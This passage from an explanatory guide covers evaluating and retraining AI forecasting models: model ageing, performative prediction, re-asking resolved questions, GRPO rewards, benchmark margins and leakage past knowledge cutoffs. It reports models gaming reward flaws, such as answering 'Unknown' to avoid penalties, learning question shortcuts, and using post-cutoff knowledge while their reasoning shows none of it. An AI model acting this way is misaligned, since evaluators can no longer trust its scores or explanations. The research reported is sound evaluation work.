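| Old model | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Successor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The successor does better than the old model on both sets, by 0.03 on the old questions and 0.04 on the new. Both models do worse on the new questions, the old model by 0.04 and the successor by 0.03. The old model's score on the old questions and the successor's score on the new ones are both 0.20 because the model's improvement and the harder questions happen to cancel out.

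The successor's lead is 0.01 larger on the new questions. That difference could be noise, since confirming one this small takes a great many questions. The old model's knowledge may also be out of date. The 0.17 is also somewhat suspect, because the successor may have learned the answers to old questions from its training text.

The developer can get the 0.24 only while the old model still runs, so it should ask both models each new set of questions before retiring the old one. Otherwise it has to estimate how hard the questions were. *An IRT forecasting model* borrows a method from educational testing for this. A forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast, so the method estimates the difficulty of every event and the skill of every forecaster together. The method requires forecasters to have answered some of the same questions.

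ForecastBench adjusts its scores for the difficulty of the questions. Good Judgment notes that its Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and that the benchmark now scores AI systems on entirely different ones. For questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, *The copier line* reports that the benchmark measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the market price implied a 70 per cent chance of an event that didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.49. A model that forecast 60 per cent has a squared error of 0.36, which is 0.13 better than the market. This method assumes that markets forecast equally well over time, but they may get better or worse.

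The two-by-two table can't show why the new questions are harder. The developer may have chosen questions with closer odds this year, or the world may have become less predictable. Less predictable events can worsen scores even if the models' reasoning is as good as before, because chance alone adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the expected Brier score, where *p* is the probability of the event. If the chance of insolvency rises from 5 to 10 per cent for every supplier, the best achievable expected score worsens from 0.048 to 0.09.

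Recurring questions help separate these explanations. Every September the manufacturer can ask whether each supplier will file for insolvency within twelve months, using the same wording and resolution rule. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the old model's score must come from changes in the world, from the model's knowledge going out of date, or from luck. If its score on the recurring questions stays the same while its score on the whole set worsens from 0.20 to 0.24, the other questions have become harder. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench generates its dataset questions automatically, so the same kinds of question can come up in every round.

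However, the cases may change even when the question stays the same. Suppliers that failed last year are no longer on the list, and new ones have joined it. The manufacturer should also compare scores for subgroups that have changed little, such as German firms of a certain size.

### How quickly unchanged models get worse

Some unchanged models have lasted more than a decade with little loss in performance, while others have become much worse within two years. The manufacturer therefore can't assume that old results are nearly current.

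Esbenshade and colleagues trained several kinds of models on American pupils who were in ninth grade in 2006, then applied them unchanged to every ninth-grade class up to 2020. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pupil who graduates above one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two best models, random forest and XGBoost, both combine many decision trees. By the last year, random forest had fallen from 0.85 to 0.84 and XGBoost from 0.86 to 0.83. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, fell from 0.86 to 0.78.

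The difference between the methods may not hold in general. When the researchers trained on three classes instead of one, logistic regression never fell below 0.82, while the other two methods fell to about 0.80. They also cite a study of pupils who game an online tutoring system, in which simple decision trees held up better over time than XGBoost.

Under Esbenshade and colleagues' rule for a clean test, the test pupils enter only after the training outcomes are known, so testing predictions of a four-year outcome takes eight years of data. Training on the ninth-graders of 2015 and testing on those of 2016 would be quicker, but nobody could have trained that model in time to use it on the 2016 class. A new graduation rule in 2017 would have affected both classes, so the model's test results would have benefited from information that wasn't available in 2016. A clean test of the manufacturer's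 one-year forecasts requires two years of data.

In this study, ordinary tests gave results fairly close to those of the clean tests. The rule matters more for small datasets. When the researchers trained separate models for four school districts, three stayed reasonably accurate, but the fourth lost accuracy rapidly, even during the years that supplied its training data. Small districts are also the least likely to have eight years of usable records.

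A model's AUC can stay stable while its probabilities become less accurate. The researchers were surprised to find no clear decline in AUC during the pandemic, and suggest that the pandemic may have lowered every pupil's chance of graduating without changing how pupils ranked. Such a change would show up in a Brier score but not in the AUC. The manufacturer's model could likewise still rank suppliers correctly while giving each one half its current risk.

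Language models' accuracy has declined much faster in some tests. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested eight unchanged models on more than 31,000 questions generated from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.7 to 50.7 per cent on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50, and from 58.3 to 51.7 per cent on multiple choice, where guessing gives 25. GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, was April 2023. It correctly answered 67 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about 2022, 56 per cent of those about 2023 and 52 per cent of those about 2024.

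Much of this decline comes from a change in the task. A model with a 2023 cutoff can remember events from 2020 but has to predict those from 2024. The models also sometimes refused to answer, which counted as an error and pulled two of them below chance on true-or-false questions. In late 2024, the researchers changed the models that wrote the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that even weak classifiers could exceed 80 per cent on the true-or-false questions by using shortcuts, so the scores may not reflect forecasting skill very well.

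When Dai and colleagues let models search articles published up to the day before each outcome, accuracy improved but still fell over the years. Most models declined even when they received the article containing the answer. The researchers infer that the models' internal representations of language and events had become outdated. The manufacturer may therefore be unable to keep an old model up to date by giving it a fresh file on each supplier.

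*Test of Time* suggests that this may not apply to every task. Zhang and colleagues used the same scientific papers to create two kinds of question. Models mostly scored lower at filling in missing words from the abstracts of papers published after their knowledge cutoff. But their average accuracy on multi-step problems, which another language model had written from the papers, rose by 2.2 percentage points after the cutoff. Some apparent ageing may therefore occur because a model hasn't memorised the newer text, even though its ability to reason is unaffected.

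A model's training cutoff isn't always a sharp boundary in what it knows. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were steadily less accurate on more recent medical guidelines, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. It suggests that recent guidelines appear less often in training text than older ones, which other documents have had years to cite.

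Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, isolated the effect of a model's age on its error. They trained a separate small language model on web text from each year and tested it on text from every year. From each model's error, they subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year, to correct for how difficult that year's text was. The remaining error grew with the distance between training and test years, and it was larger on text from after the training year than on text from before it. A developer can do something similar by comparing an old model's score on new questions with that of an otherwise similar model trained recently.

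The same researchers found that an unchanged model can appear to improve. Two versions of GPT-5.6 were worse at predicting citations for more recent scientific papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news articles. In tests of 19 open models on 12 datasets, older results predicted later performance less accurately, whether performance rose or fell. The amount of change can also depend on the subject. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes earlier work in which models adapted to a particular field got much worse over time on news, social media and science, but less so on food reviews.

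These studies don't give a general rate of decay that the manufacturer could apply to its own model. The graduation models received every pupil's current grades and attendance, and the researchers judged them only on how well they ranked pupils. Most of the language models had to rely on old knowledge. The manufacturer's model is somewhere between the two, because it gets a current file but interprets it with knowledge from its training. Running it on the recurring supplier questions each year is the most direct way to find out how fast it is ageing.

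### When the prediction changes the outcome

The last of the five causes is *performative prediction*, in which a prediction influences the event it is about. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people its model predicts will default. The higher payments make them more likely to default. A prediction can also make the predicted event less likely. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that when a traffic forecast shows a jam on a road, drivers avoid that road and the jam may never form.

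Suppose that 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that lenders charge more when the predicted risk is higher, so that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. If the model forecasts a probability *f*, the default rate is 0.10 + 0.5*f*. A forecast of 20 per cent then produces a default rate of 20 per cent, and the model looks perfectly calibrated even though its forecasts caused half of the defaults.

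A diagnosis that starts from misses would not find this problem, because the prediction matches the outcome. According to *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves. Other scholars replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible in such settings, and shows that they are often undesirable.

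Grading a successor against the old outcomes is now misleading. If the successor forecasts that 10 per cent of the same borrowers will default, it appears to be ten points too low, because 20 per cent did. But if the lender had used that forecast to set interest rates, only 15 per cent would have defaulted, and the forecast would have been five points too low.

Performativity is most dangerous when a forecast is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it, and warns that the altered data are then used in the next round of training. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30 per cent risk of a serious illness, doctors treat them all, and five fall ill. The model's average Brier score is 0.11, whereas a successor that predicted 5 per cent would score 0.048 (lower is better). Training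 on these outcomes therefore rewards the successor for predicting a low risk. If doctors trusted that prediction and stopped treating such patients, about 30 in 100 would fall ill.

An outcome can't be used to grade a forecast if the forecast may have changed the outcome substantially and nobody can estimate by how much. This is true of the 100 patients' outcomes, because doctors treated all of them and no similar patients went untreated. If doctors had not seen the forecasts for some randomly chosen patients, those patients' outcomes could be used like any others, but withholding a warning about a serious illness would rarely be ethical. The manufacturer could more easily keep its purchasing department from seeing the forecasts for a random tenth of its minor suppliers.

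The dates in the record may show whether the manufacturer can grade its forecast for the foundry. It can do so as usual if the foundry's troubles began before the foundry heard about the second supplier. If the foundry's finances were sound until the orders fell, the insolvency can't show whether 20 per cent was too low in September. In that case, the manufacturer should leave the foundry out when it scores forecasts, but keep the case as evidence about what happens when it brings in a second supplier.

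## Putting the old questions to the successor

Once a question has resolved, a developer can put it to the successor as if it were still open and score the answer immediately. Researchers call this *pastcasting* or *backtesting*, and *re-asking* is a plainer name for it. For the foundry, the manufacturer would do the following:

1. Take the question and its resolution rule from the record, unchanged.
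2. Restore the information available on the decision date. The successor gets the frozen copies from the foundry's file. The instructions give the date as 1 September 2025, and the software blocks access to anything newer.
3. Let the successor answer, preferably several times, since its answers vary from run to run.
4. Score the answer against the outcome, here the insolvency filing of August 2026.
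5. Use the scores to improve the successor. A developer can train its weights on them. A customer who can't do that can rewrite the instructions, correct the probabilities afterwards or choose a different model.

None of these steps uses the old model's answer of 20 per cent, so the method also works for questions no model ever answered. If the manufacturer has dated files on 50 suppliers that it never showed the old model, it can ask the successor about them now, as long as the successor hasn't already learned the outcomes. It should ask again about all 400 of its original suppliers, not only the 29 that failed.

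### Weather services do the same with new models

Weather services run new models over past dates and call the results *reforecasts* or *hindcasts*. Every weather model has systematic errors. A model might forecast nights in a certain valley two degrees too warm, and a service that has compared enough forecasts with measurements can subtract the two degrees. A new version has different errors. If it forecasts the same nights one degree too cold, subtracting two degrees would make the forecast three degrees too cold.

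To work out a correction for a new model, a weather service starts the model from the recorded state of the atmosphere on past dates and compares its forecasts with what happened. If the service instead waited to collect a few years of new forecasts, it would probably have replaced the model by then. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, runs its current model from the same calendar dates in each of the past twenty years.

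Corrections to a language model's probabilities also become outdated when the model is replaced. The old model gave suppliers with a loan due a 20 per cent chance of insolvency and 32 per cent of them failed, so the manufacturer might have started adding 12 points to such forecasts. If the successor already gives these suppliers 30 per cent, the old correction would raise its forecasts to 42 per cent, 10 points above the true rate. The manufacturer can ask the successor last year's questions and work out a new correction before using its forecasts.

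Reforecasts also show a weakness of the method. Older observations are sparser because there were fewer satellites, so a reforecast can be less accurate than a live forecast from the same model. Likewise, a supplier file from 2025 may contain less information than one the successor would assemble itself. If so, the successor's scores on old questions understate how well it would do in use.

### From scores to training

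Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a version of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. With *p* for the forecast and *y* for the outcome (1 or 0), the reward for each answer is the logarithmic score:

reward = *y* · ln(*p*) + (1 − *y*) · ln(1 − *p*)

For *K* answers, of which there were four here, the *advantage* of answer *i* is its reward minus the average:

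advantage(*i*) = reward(*i*) − [reward(1) + … + reward(*K*)] / *K*

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It acts on all the text leading up to the forecast, so it reinforces the reasoning along with the number. Subtracting the average keeps training from discouraging even the best of the four answers when a surprising outcome lowers all four rewards.

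The table applies the formulas to four invented answers about the foundry. The last column shows the advantage averaged across many similar firms, assuming one in five of them fails.

| Forecast | Reward if the foundry fails | Advantage if it fails | Advantage if it survives | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.85 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.16 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
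| 30% | −1.20 | +0.25 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| 50% | −0.69 | +0.76 | −0.35 | −0.13 |

The foundry failed, so this one question pushes the successor towards 50 per cent, even if 20 per cent was right. Over many such firms, the effect of luck cancels out and the 20 per cent answer has the highest average advantage.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. With the figures in the table, this would give the 10 per cent answer the highest average advantage, 0.58, compared with 0.39 for the correct answer of 20 per cent. The four rewards are closer together when a firm survives, which is the more common outcome, so the division magnifies the advantage of low forecasts and the model learns to be overconfident.

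*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a smaller model trained on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With the division, 39 per cent of the model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the probability scale, compared with 8 per cent without it. The version without the division sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-answer, so the researchers added penalties for unreadable text.

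They also used each question only once, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting, in which the model learned the outcomes instead of how to forecast. The manufacturer's 400 outcomes are enough for a useful test, but the experiments described here trained on thousands of questions, and the manufacturer can't make up the difference by repeating its own.

### What training on old questions has achieved

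Training improved the score of Turtel and colleagues' model on the Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model only lowered its score to 0.239, and a sister model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The training forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025 and the test forecasts from February 2025 onwards, so the model had to apply what it learned to a later period.

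Much of the gain probably came from better calibration. The average gap between the model's probabilities and how often events happened fell from 22 percentage points to 10. A gap of 22 points adds at least 0.22², or about 0.05, to a Brier score, and the score improved by 0.068 in total. So a developer might get part of the benefit more easily by correcting the untrained model's probabilities, as weather services correct temperature forecasts.

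Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?". *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, its March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, describes the work. Before training, research agents gathered background for each question and stored a summary, which the model read instead of doing its own search. The reward was based on the Brier score, which Mantic found more stable than the logarithmic score, possibly because a single bad forecast can't produce an extremely large penalty.

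On questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 points, marginally ahead of the best general-purpose models. Answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0 points, and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain is equivalent to a rise from 65 to 69 per cent in the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the true outcome. Without the stored research and Mantic's forecasting tools, the model gained only three points and never reached the starting score of the version that had them.

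This result is weaker because Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, well past the test tournament. A summary written for a question about November 2025 could mention how an event in the spring turned out, so the model may have learned some of the test answers during training. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by training only on forecasts made before the test period.

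Both experiments needed thousands of resolved questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) made them from daily news. One language model read about 248,000 articles and wrote up to three questions from each, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model threw out ambiguous questions. More than 40 per cent of the selected questions gave away the answer, and the second model rewrote these. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained.

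Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse, and *Curating the Future* (2026), a later version of the paper, attributes this to shortcuts that the model learned from flaws in the questions. OpenForecaster-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on the filtered questions, had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 new questions from other news outlets.

The reward also had to change, because the model must give a name or place as well as a probability for these questions. When Chandak and colleagues used only a form of the Brier score as the reward, the model could answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence without penalty, and it did so about 40 per cent of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4 per cent.

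Questions written from news have a bias that filtering doesn't remove, because the writer already knows what was newsworthy. For example, asking who will be confirmed as prime minister by 17 July reveals that a confirmation is likely. The manufacturer avoids this bias by asking the same question about every supplier, whether or not anything happened to it.

None of these experiments tested forecasts a year ahead. Turtel and colleagues used horizons of days to several weeks, and Mantic's test came from a quarterly tournament. Chandak and colleagues gave their model news up to a month before each resolution date. They also examined its forecasts for events up to 2028, but only for consistency, such as whether the probabilities of related events fitted together, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong. None of the three trained a deployed model on its own forecasts as they came due.

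Results at short horizons may not carry over to longer ones. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecaster, compared two software frameworks for running Claude Opus 4.8 as a research agent. It found them equally accurate 30 days ahead, but at 60 days its own framework scored 0.145 and the other scored 0.154. The 60-day difference comes from one comparison among several and could be due to chance, but a test limited to 30 days could not have detected it.

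Developers can't easily fill this gap, because a clean test needs questions that were asked after the successor's knowledge cutoff and have already resolved. The longest delay they can test is therefore the time since the cutoff. FutureSearch lists a cutoff of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, so nobody can cleanly test it on twelve-month questions before April 2027, and by then it may have been replaced.

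### Fixed summaries and searchable archives

A developer can restore the old information by giving the successor a fixed summary prepared earlier, as Mantic did, or by letting it search a frozen archive of documents from before the decision date. A summary is easy to reuse and gives every model the same evidence, so differences in score come from judgement. With an archive, the successor also has to decide what to look for, as it would in real use.

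Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tried both on 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had resolved by the end of that year. The researchers, who work at FutureSearch, had stored an average of about 10,100 web pages for each question. These are the Brier scores of four models with simple instructions:

| Model | Own research in the archive | Fixed summary |
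|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus did much better when it did its own research, while the other three models' results changed little. Opus came first with the archive, but Gemini came first with the summaries. If the manufacturer tests possible successors only on the file the old model read, it may reject the one that would have been best at finding information for itself.

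Fixed summaries can still be used to test whether a new version has better judgement. Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same summaries and instructions that Gemini 3.0 Pro had used, and the Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement ran from 0.002 to 0.016.

For training, summaries may limit how far a model can improve. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained small models that could read news summaries or old versions of Wikipedia articles. One with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, which is not the same as predicting outcomes more accurately. In an informal account of this line of work, Levy reports that training on prepared summaries stopped helping at a level that depended on how much the summaries contained, and that results improved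 further once the model could search for itself. This is one person's report, and its main test used only 100 questions.

Other evidence also suggests that search matters. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026, and all eight did better when they could search. The models that read more pages generally improved more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and improved comparatively little.

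Developers can also use archives for training. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 18.8 million dated news articles with 1,568 Polymarket events and had models forecast each event on several successive dates. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the searches and forecasts that a larger one had made on earlier events. On 230 later events, the smaller model's Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749, and it used its research tools more than twice as often.

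Those scores look high because many questions had several possible answers, and the researchers summed the squared errors over all of them. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771. The small model therefore went from much worse than an even guess to slightly better. This shows that the archive can support training, but not that it produces a good forecaster. The market prices from the same dates scored 0.498, better than all 12 models the researchers tested.

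*FutureSim* (2026) replays the news one day at a time from an archive of 7.36 million articles. A model can read only what newspapers had published by the current date in the simulation. The manufacturer was in a similar position between September 2025 and August 2026, when new information about the foundry kept arriving and the model could have revised its forecast.

Because an archive contains only what someone collected, Wang and colleagues supplement theirs with live web pages. Another model first checks that each page's text was public before the decision date, and it rejected 16 per cent of the pages. Wang and colleagues also criticise FutureSearch's archive for ranking its results with a live Google search, since later events can make a page more prominent and move it up the list, which hints at the outcome. A ranking computed from the archive alone doesn't have this problem.

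General news archives would cover banks and energy prices but would rarely mention a small foundry, so for information about the foundry the manufacturer depends on the documents it saved itself.

### How many questions a comparison needs

FutureSearch improves its forecaster by re-asking old questions. Its post describes a benchmark of 1,907 resolved questions, each with a frozen archive of tens of thousands of web pages. A run costs about $1 per question, or roughly $2,000 for the whole set, and produces results within hours. The newest models cost more than $3 per question at their most thorough settings.

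FutureSearch is describing its own product and keeps the details secret. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* also reports the scores, but takes them from FutureSearch's website, so it isn't an independent check.

The comparisons are *paired*, meaning that both systems answer the same questions and FutureSearch averages the difference between their scores on each one. This removes most of the uncertainty about how hard the questions are. On a later version of the benchmark with 2,386 questions, FutureSearch's system scored 0.116 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120. Their separate confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.109 to 0.123 and 0.113 to 0.128), but the paired difference is clear. If the two systems were equally good, the probability of a gap that large would be less than 1 in 1,000.

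In the original post, FutureSearch's system led the best single model in its table, Claude Opus 4.8, by 0.010 on 1,810 questions that both had answered, with an interval of about 0.003 either side. Liptay and colleagues equate such a lead with being 10 percentage points closer to the truth on every question, or 50 points closer on one question in 25.

The width of the interval depends on the number of questions *n* and on *s*, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores on a question:

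margin of error = 1.96 · *s* / √*n*

Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many questions. FutureSearch's figures imply that *s* was about 0.065. For Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 it was about 0.13, because their scores on individual questions differed more. The table shows the margins these values would give.

| Questions | Margin if *s* = 0.065 | Margin if *s* = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.013 | ±0.026 |
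| 400 | ±0.006 | ±0.013 |
| 1,900 | ±0.003 | ±0.006 |
| 7,600 | ±0.0015 | ±0.003 |

With its 400 suppliers, the manufacturer could probably detect a difference of 0.02 between two models, but not one of 0.005. Some differences are too small for any realistic set of questions to detect. FutureSearch found a gap of 0.0005 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and expects a set several times larger would still show a tie.

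These margins assume that the questions are independent, but questions about suppliers with the same bank are not. The manufacturer's comparison also depends heavily on the 29 suppliers that failed, since two sensible models will give most healthy firms a similar low risk. The comparison is therefore probably less certain than the formula indicates. Running the test once on all the suppliers would cost only about $400 at FutureSearch's cost per question.

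### Tuning to the old questions

A team that tests every change on the same old questions can end up with a system that does better on those questions but hardly better on others. Suppose the team tries 20 new sets of instructions, none of which makes a real difference. With a margin of error of ±0.003, the best-scoring of the 20 would appear to improve the score by about 0.003 by chance. If the team adopts it and repeats the process, the score on the old questions keeps improving while the system's forecasts get no better.

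Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their best system's lead may partly reflect this kind of overfitting. FutureSearch acknowledges the same about its larger benchmark, but says it relies on live tournaments as the final test. Nobody can tune a system to questions that haven't resolved, and someone else does the scoring. When FutureSearch published the post, its forecaster ranked first of 163 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. According to a later update, it ranked second of 284 there and 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench.

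These results are good evidence that the system as a whole can forecast, but they can't confirm that its lead over Opus 4.8 is 0.010 or show which of the changes helped. Tournament rankings also fluctuate: FutureSearch finished anywhere from first to 17th in eleven of Metaculus's two-week contests between June and October 2026.

There is also some evidence that results on old questions carry over to new ones. In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025), also at FutureSearch, found that forecasts on an earlier version of the benchmark were comparable to forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open.

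The manufacturer has no tournament for insolvency forecasts, but it can set aside a random third of its suppliers before any tuning. After choosing a model and instructions, it tests them on that third one time. If it keeps making changes and retesting, these suppliers become part of the tuning too. They also faced the same credit conditions as the other suppliers, so instructions that happen to suit that year would pass the test. The manufacturer can detect this problem only from the forecasts it makes this September, and the results won't arrive until next August.

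## When the successor already knows the answer

An old question tests forecasting only if the successor doesn't know the outcome. A model whose training text runs past August 2026 may have read about the foundry's insolvency, and can then recall it instead of judging the accounts. This is called *leakage*, where information from after the decision date reaches a model that is supposed to predict from that date. The information can come from the model's training text, documents it finds while answering, or the question itself.

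### Where the knowledge cutoff falls

The risk from training text depends on where the successor's knowledge cutoff falls relative to the decision and resolution dates. The table shows three hypothetical successors for the foundry question, which covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026.

| Successor's cutoff | What the manufacturer can ask | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | The original question, with the original file | 12 months |
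| 30 April 2026 | Will the foundry file between 1 May and 31 August 2026? | 4 months |
| 31 October 2026 | Nothing that is certain to be a forecast | None |

The successor's knowledge ends in January 2025, seven months before the decision date, so it can answer the question just as the old model did. It depends on the file for anything that happened in those seven months.

With a cutoff in April 2026, the successor may know about the first eight months of the forecast period. The manufacturer can move the decision date to 1 May, but that changes the question. The foundry's loan was due in March, so by May the bank had already decided whether to renew it, which was the hardest thing to predict in September. The manufacturer also needs a file compiled in May, without the suppliers that had already failed. If 12 of the 29 insolvencies came before May, 388 suppliers and 17 failures remain. The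 manufacturer can't compare the successor's scores on these with the old model's, because the old model forecast twelve months ahead.

The successor's training data, which ends in October 2026, may or may not include what happened to the foundry. Newspapers would cover the failure of a large car-parts maker, but perhaps not of a small foundry. If banks cut their lending in 2026, the successor may have learned that even if it never read about the foundry, and it would then forecast a higher chance of failure for every supplier with a loan due.

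### The longest horizon a model can learn

A developer can cleanly test a model only on horizons no longer than the time since its cutoff, and the same limit applies to training. Call the model's cutoff *K* and the date of training *T*. A clean training question has a decision date *D* no earlier than *K* and a resolution date *R* no later than *T*, so

*R* − *D* ≤ *T* − *K*

The next table applies this limit to training that starts on 1 December 2026. The cutoffs for the two open models come from *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra's April 2026 cutoff comes from FutureSearch. The table places each cutoff at the end of the month.

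| Base model | Cutoff | Longest clean horizon | Usable decision dates for twelve-month questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | June 2024 | 29 months | July 2024 to November 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (open) | December 2024 | 23 months | January to November 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 7 months | None |

All of the manufacturer's forecasts from September 2025 can serve as twelve-month training questions for the two older models, but none can for Astra. Waiting doesn't change this, because any twelve-month questions that later become clean for Astra will be new ones with decision dates after its cutoff.

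Even within the limit, longer horizons have fewer questions. For Astra, one-month questions can start at any time in the first six of the seven months, but six-month questions can start only in the first month. Those six-month questions also cover nearly the same period, so a single shock could affect most of them.

A developer that always trains its newest base model soon after finishing it can therefore never use its long-horizon outcomes at full length. Paleka and colleagues note that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, which shortens the usable period further.

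For forecasts a year ahead, an older base model may therefore be the better one to train. It starts with less knowledge and probably weaker judgement, but it can learn from outcomes that the newer model can't use. Training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score more than seven times as much as replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But these gains were measured on different questions with short horizons, and Qwen3-32B had more room to improve, so they don't show that a trained older model would beat an untrained newer one. The manufacturer can test this by giving both models the same unresolved questions and scoring their forecasts once the outcomes are known.

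### How far to trust a published cutoff

The calculation is reliable only if the cutoff date is accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users the date after which a model's answers about events become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. The date may not account for material the developer collected after the main body of training text, such as users' ratings of answers.

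Researchers asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a published cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The evidence isn't conclusive, since newspapers had already discussed a November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day. But it shows that a model's denial is poor evidence that it lacks the information.

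Researchers also report different cutoffs for the same model. Li and colleagues give June 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, while *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 January 2024. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Li and colleagues give December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the published cutoff, or using the release date instead. A model's weights can't contain anything from after its release, provided the developer doesn't change them. But instructions that the developer adds later can still reveal later events. The instructions for Anthropic's chat service reportedly included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

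The stricter rule excludes a lot of training data. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in early August 2025, so the rule allows training it on the manufacturer's forecasts from 1 September. The rule excludes the same forecasts for V3.2-Exp, because DeepSeek released that model on 29 September.

The release date also can't confirm that Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on questions it couldn't already answer. Their training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025. Unless the model's data cutoff came before the answers were known, it may have already seen answers to the training questions and to any test questions from before May 2025. Before this training, the model scored poorly on the test questions, which suggests that it remembered few of those answers, but that score doesn't show whether it remembered answers to the training questions.

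A developer can estimate a model's actual cutoff by plotting its scores by month and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its published cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 in January 2025. This suggests the published dates are roughly right for these models. The test needs many questions about widely reported events, and it can miss a small amount of later knowledge.

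### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Li and colleagues tested whether instructions can make a model set aside its later knowledge. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and told them to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model could have read the answers, and 276 resolved after the latest cutoff. If the models had complied, they should have scored about equally well on both sets.

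The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap between the two sets. The earlier questions weren't much easier, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the later ones. A comparison between two models supports the same conclusion. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which could have been trained on the answers, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which could not, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have been trained on.

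Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067), even though nearly 99 per cent of the reasoning models' explanations mentioned nothing after the permitted date. The manufacturer therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a successor's reasoning. Some violations were obvious, however. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100 per cent and cited that year's ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments.

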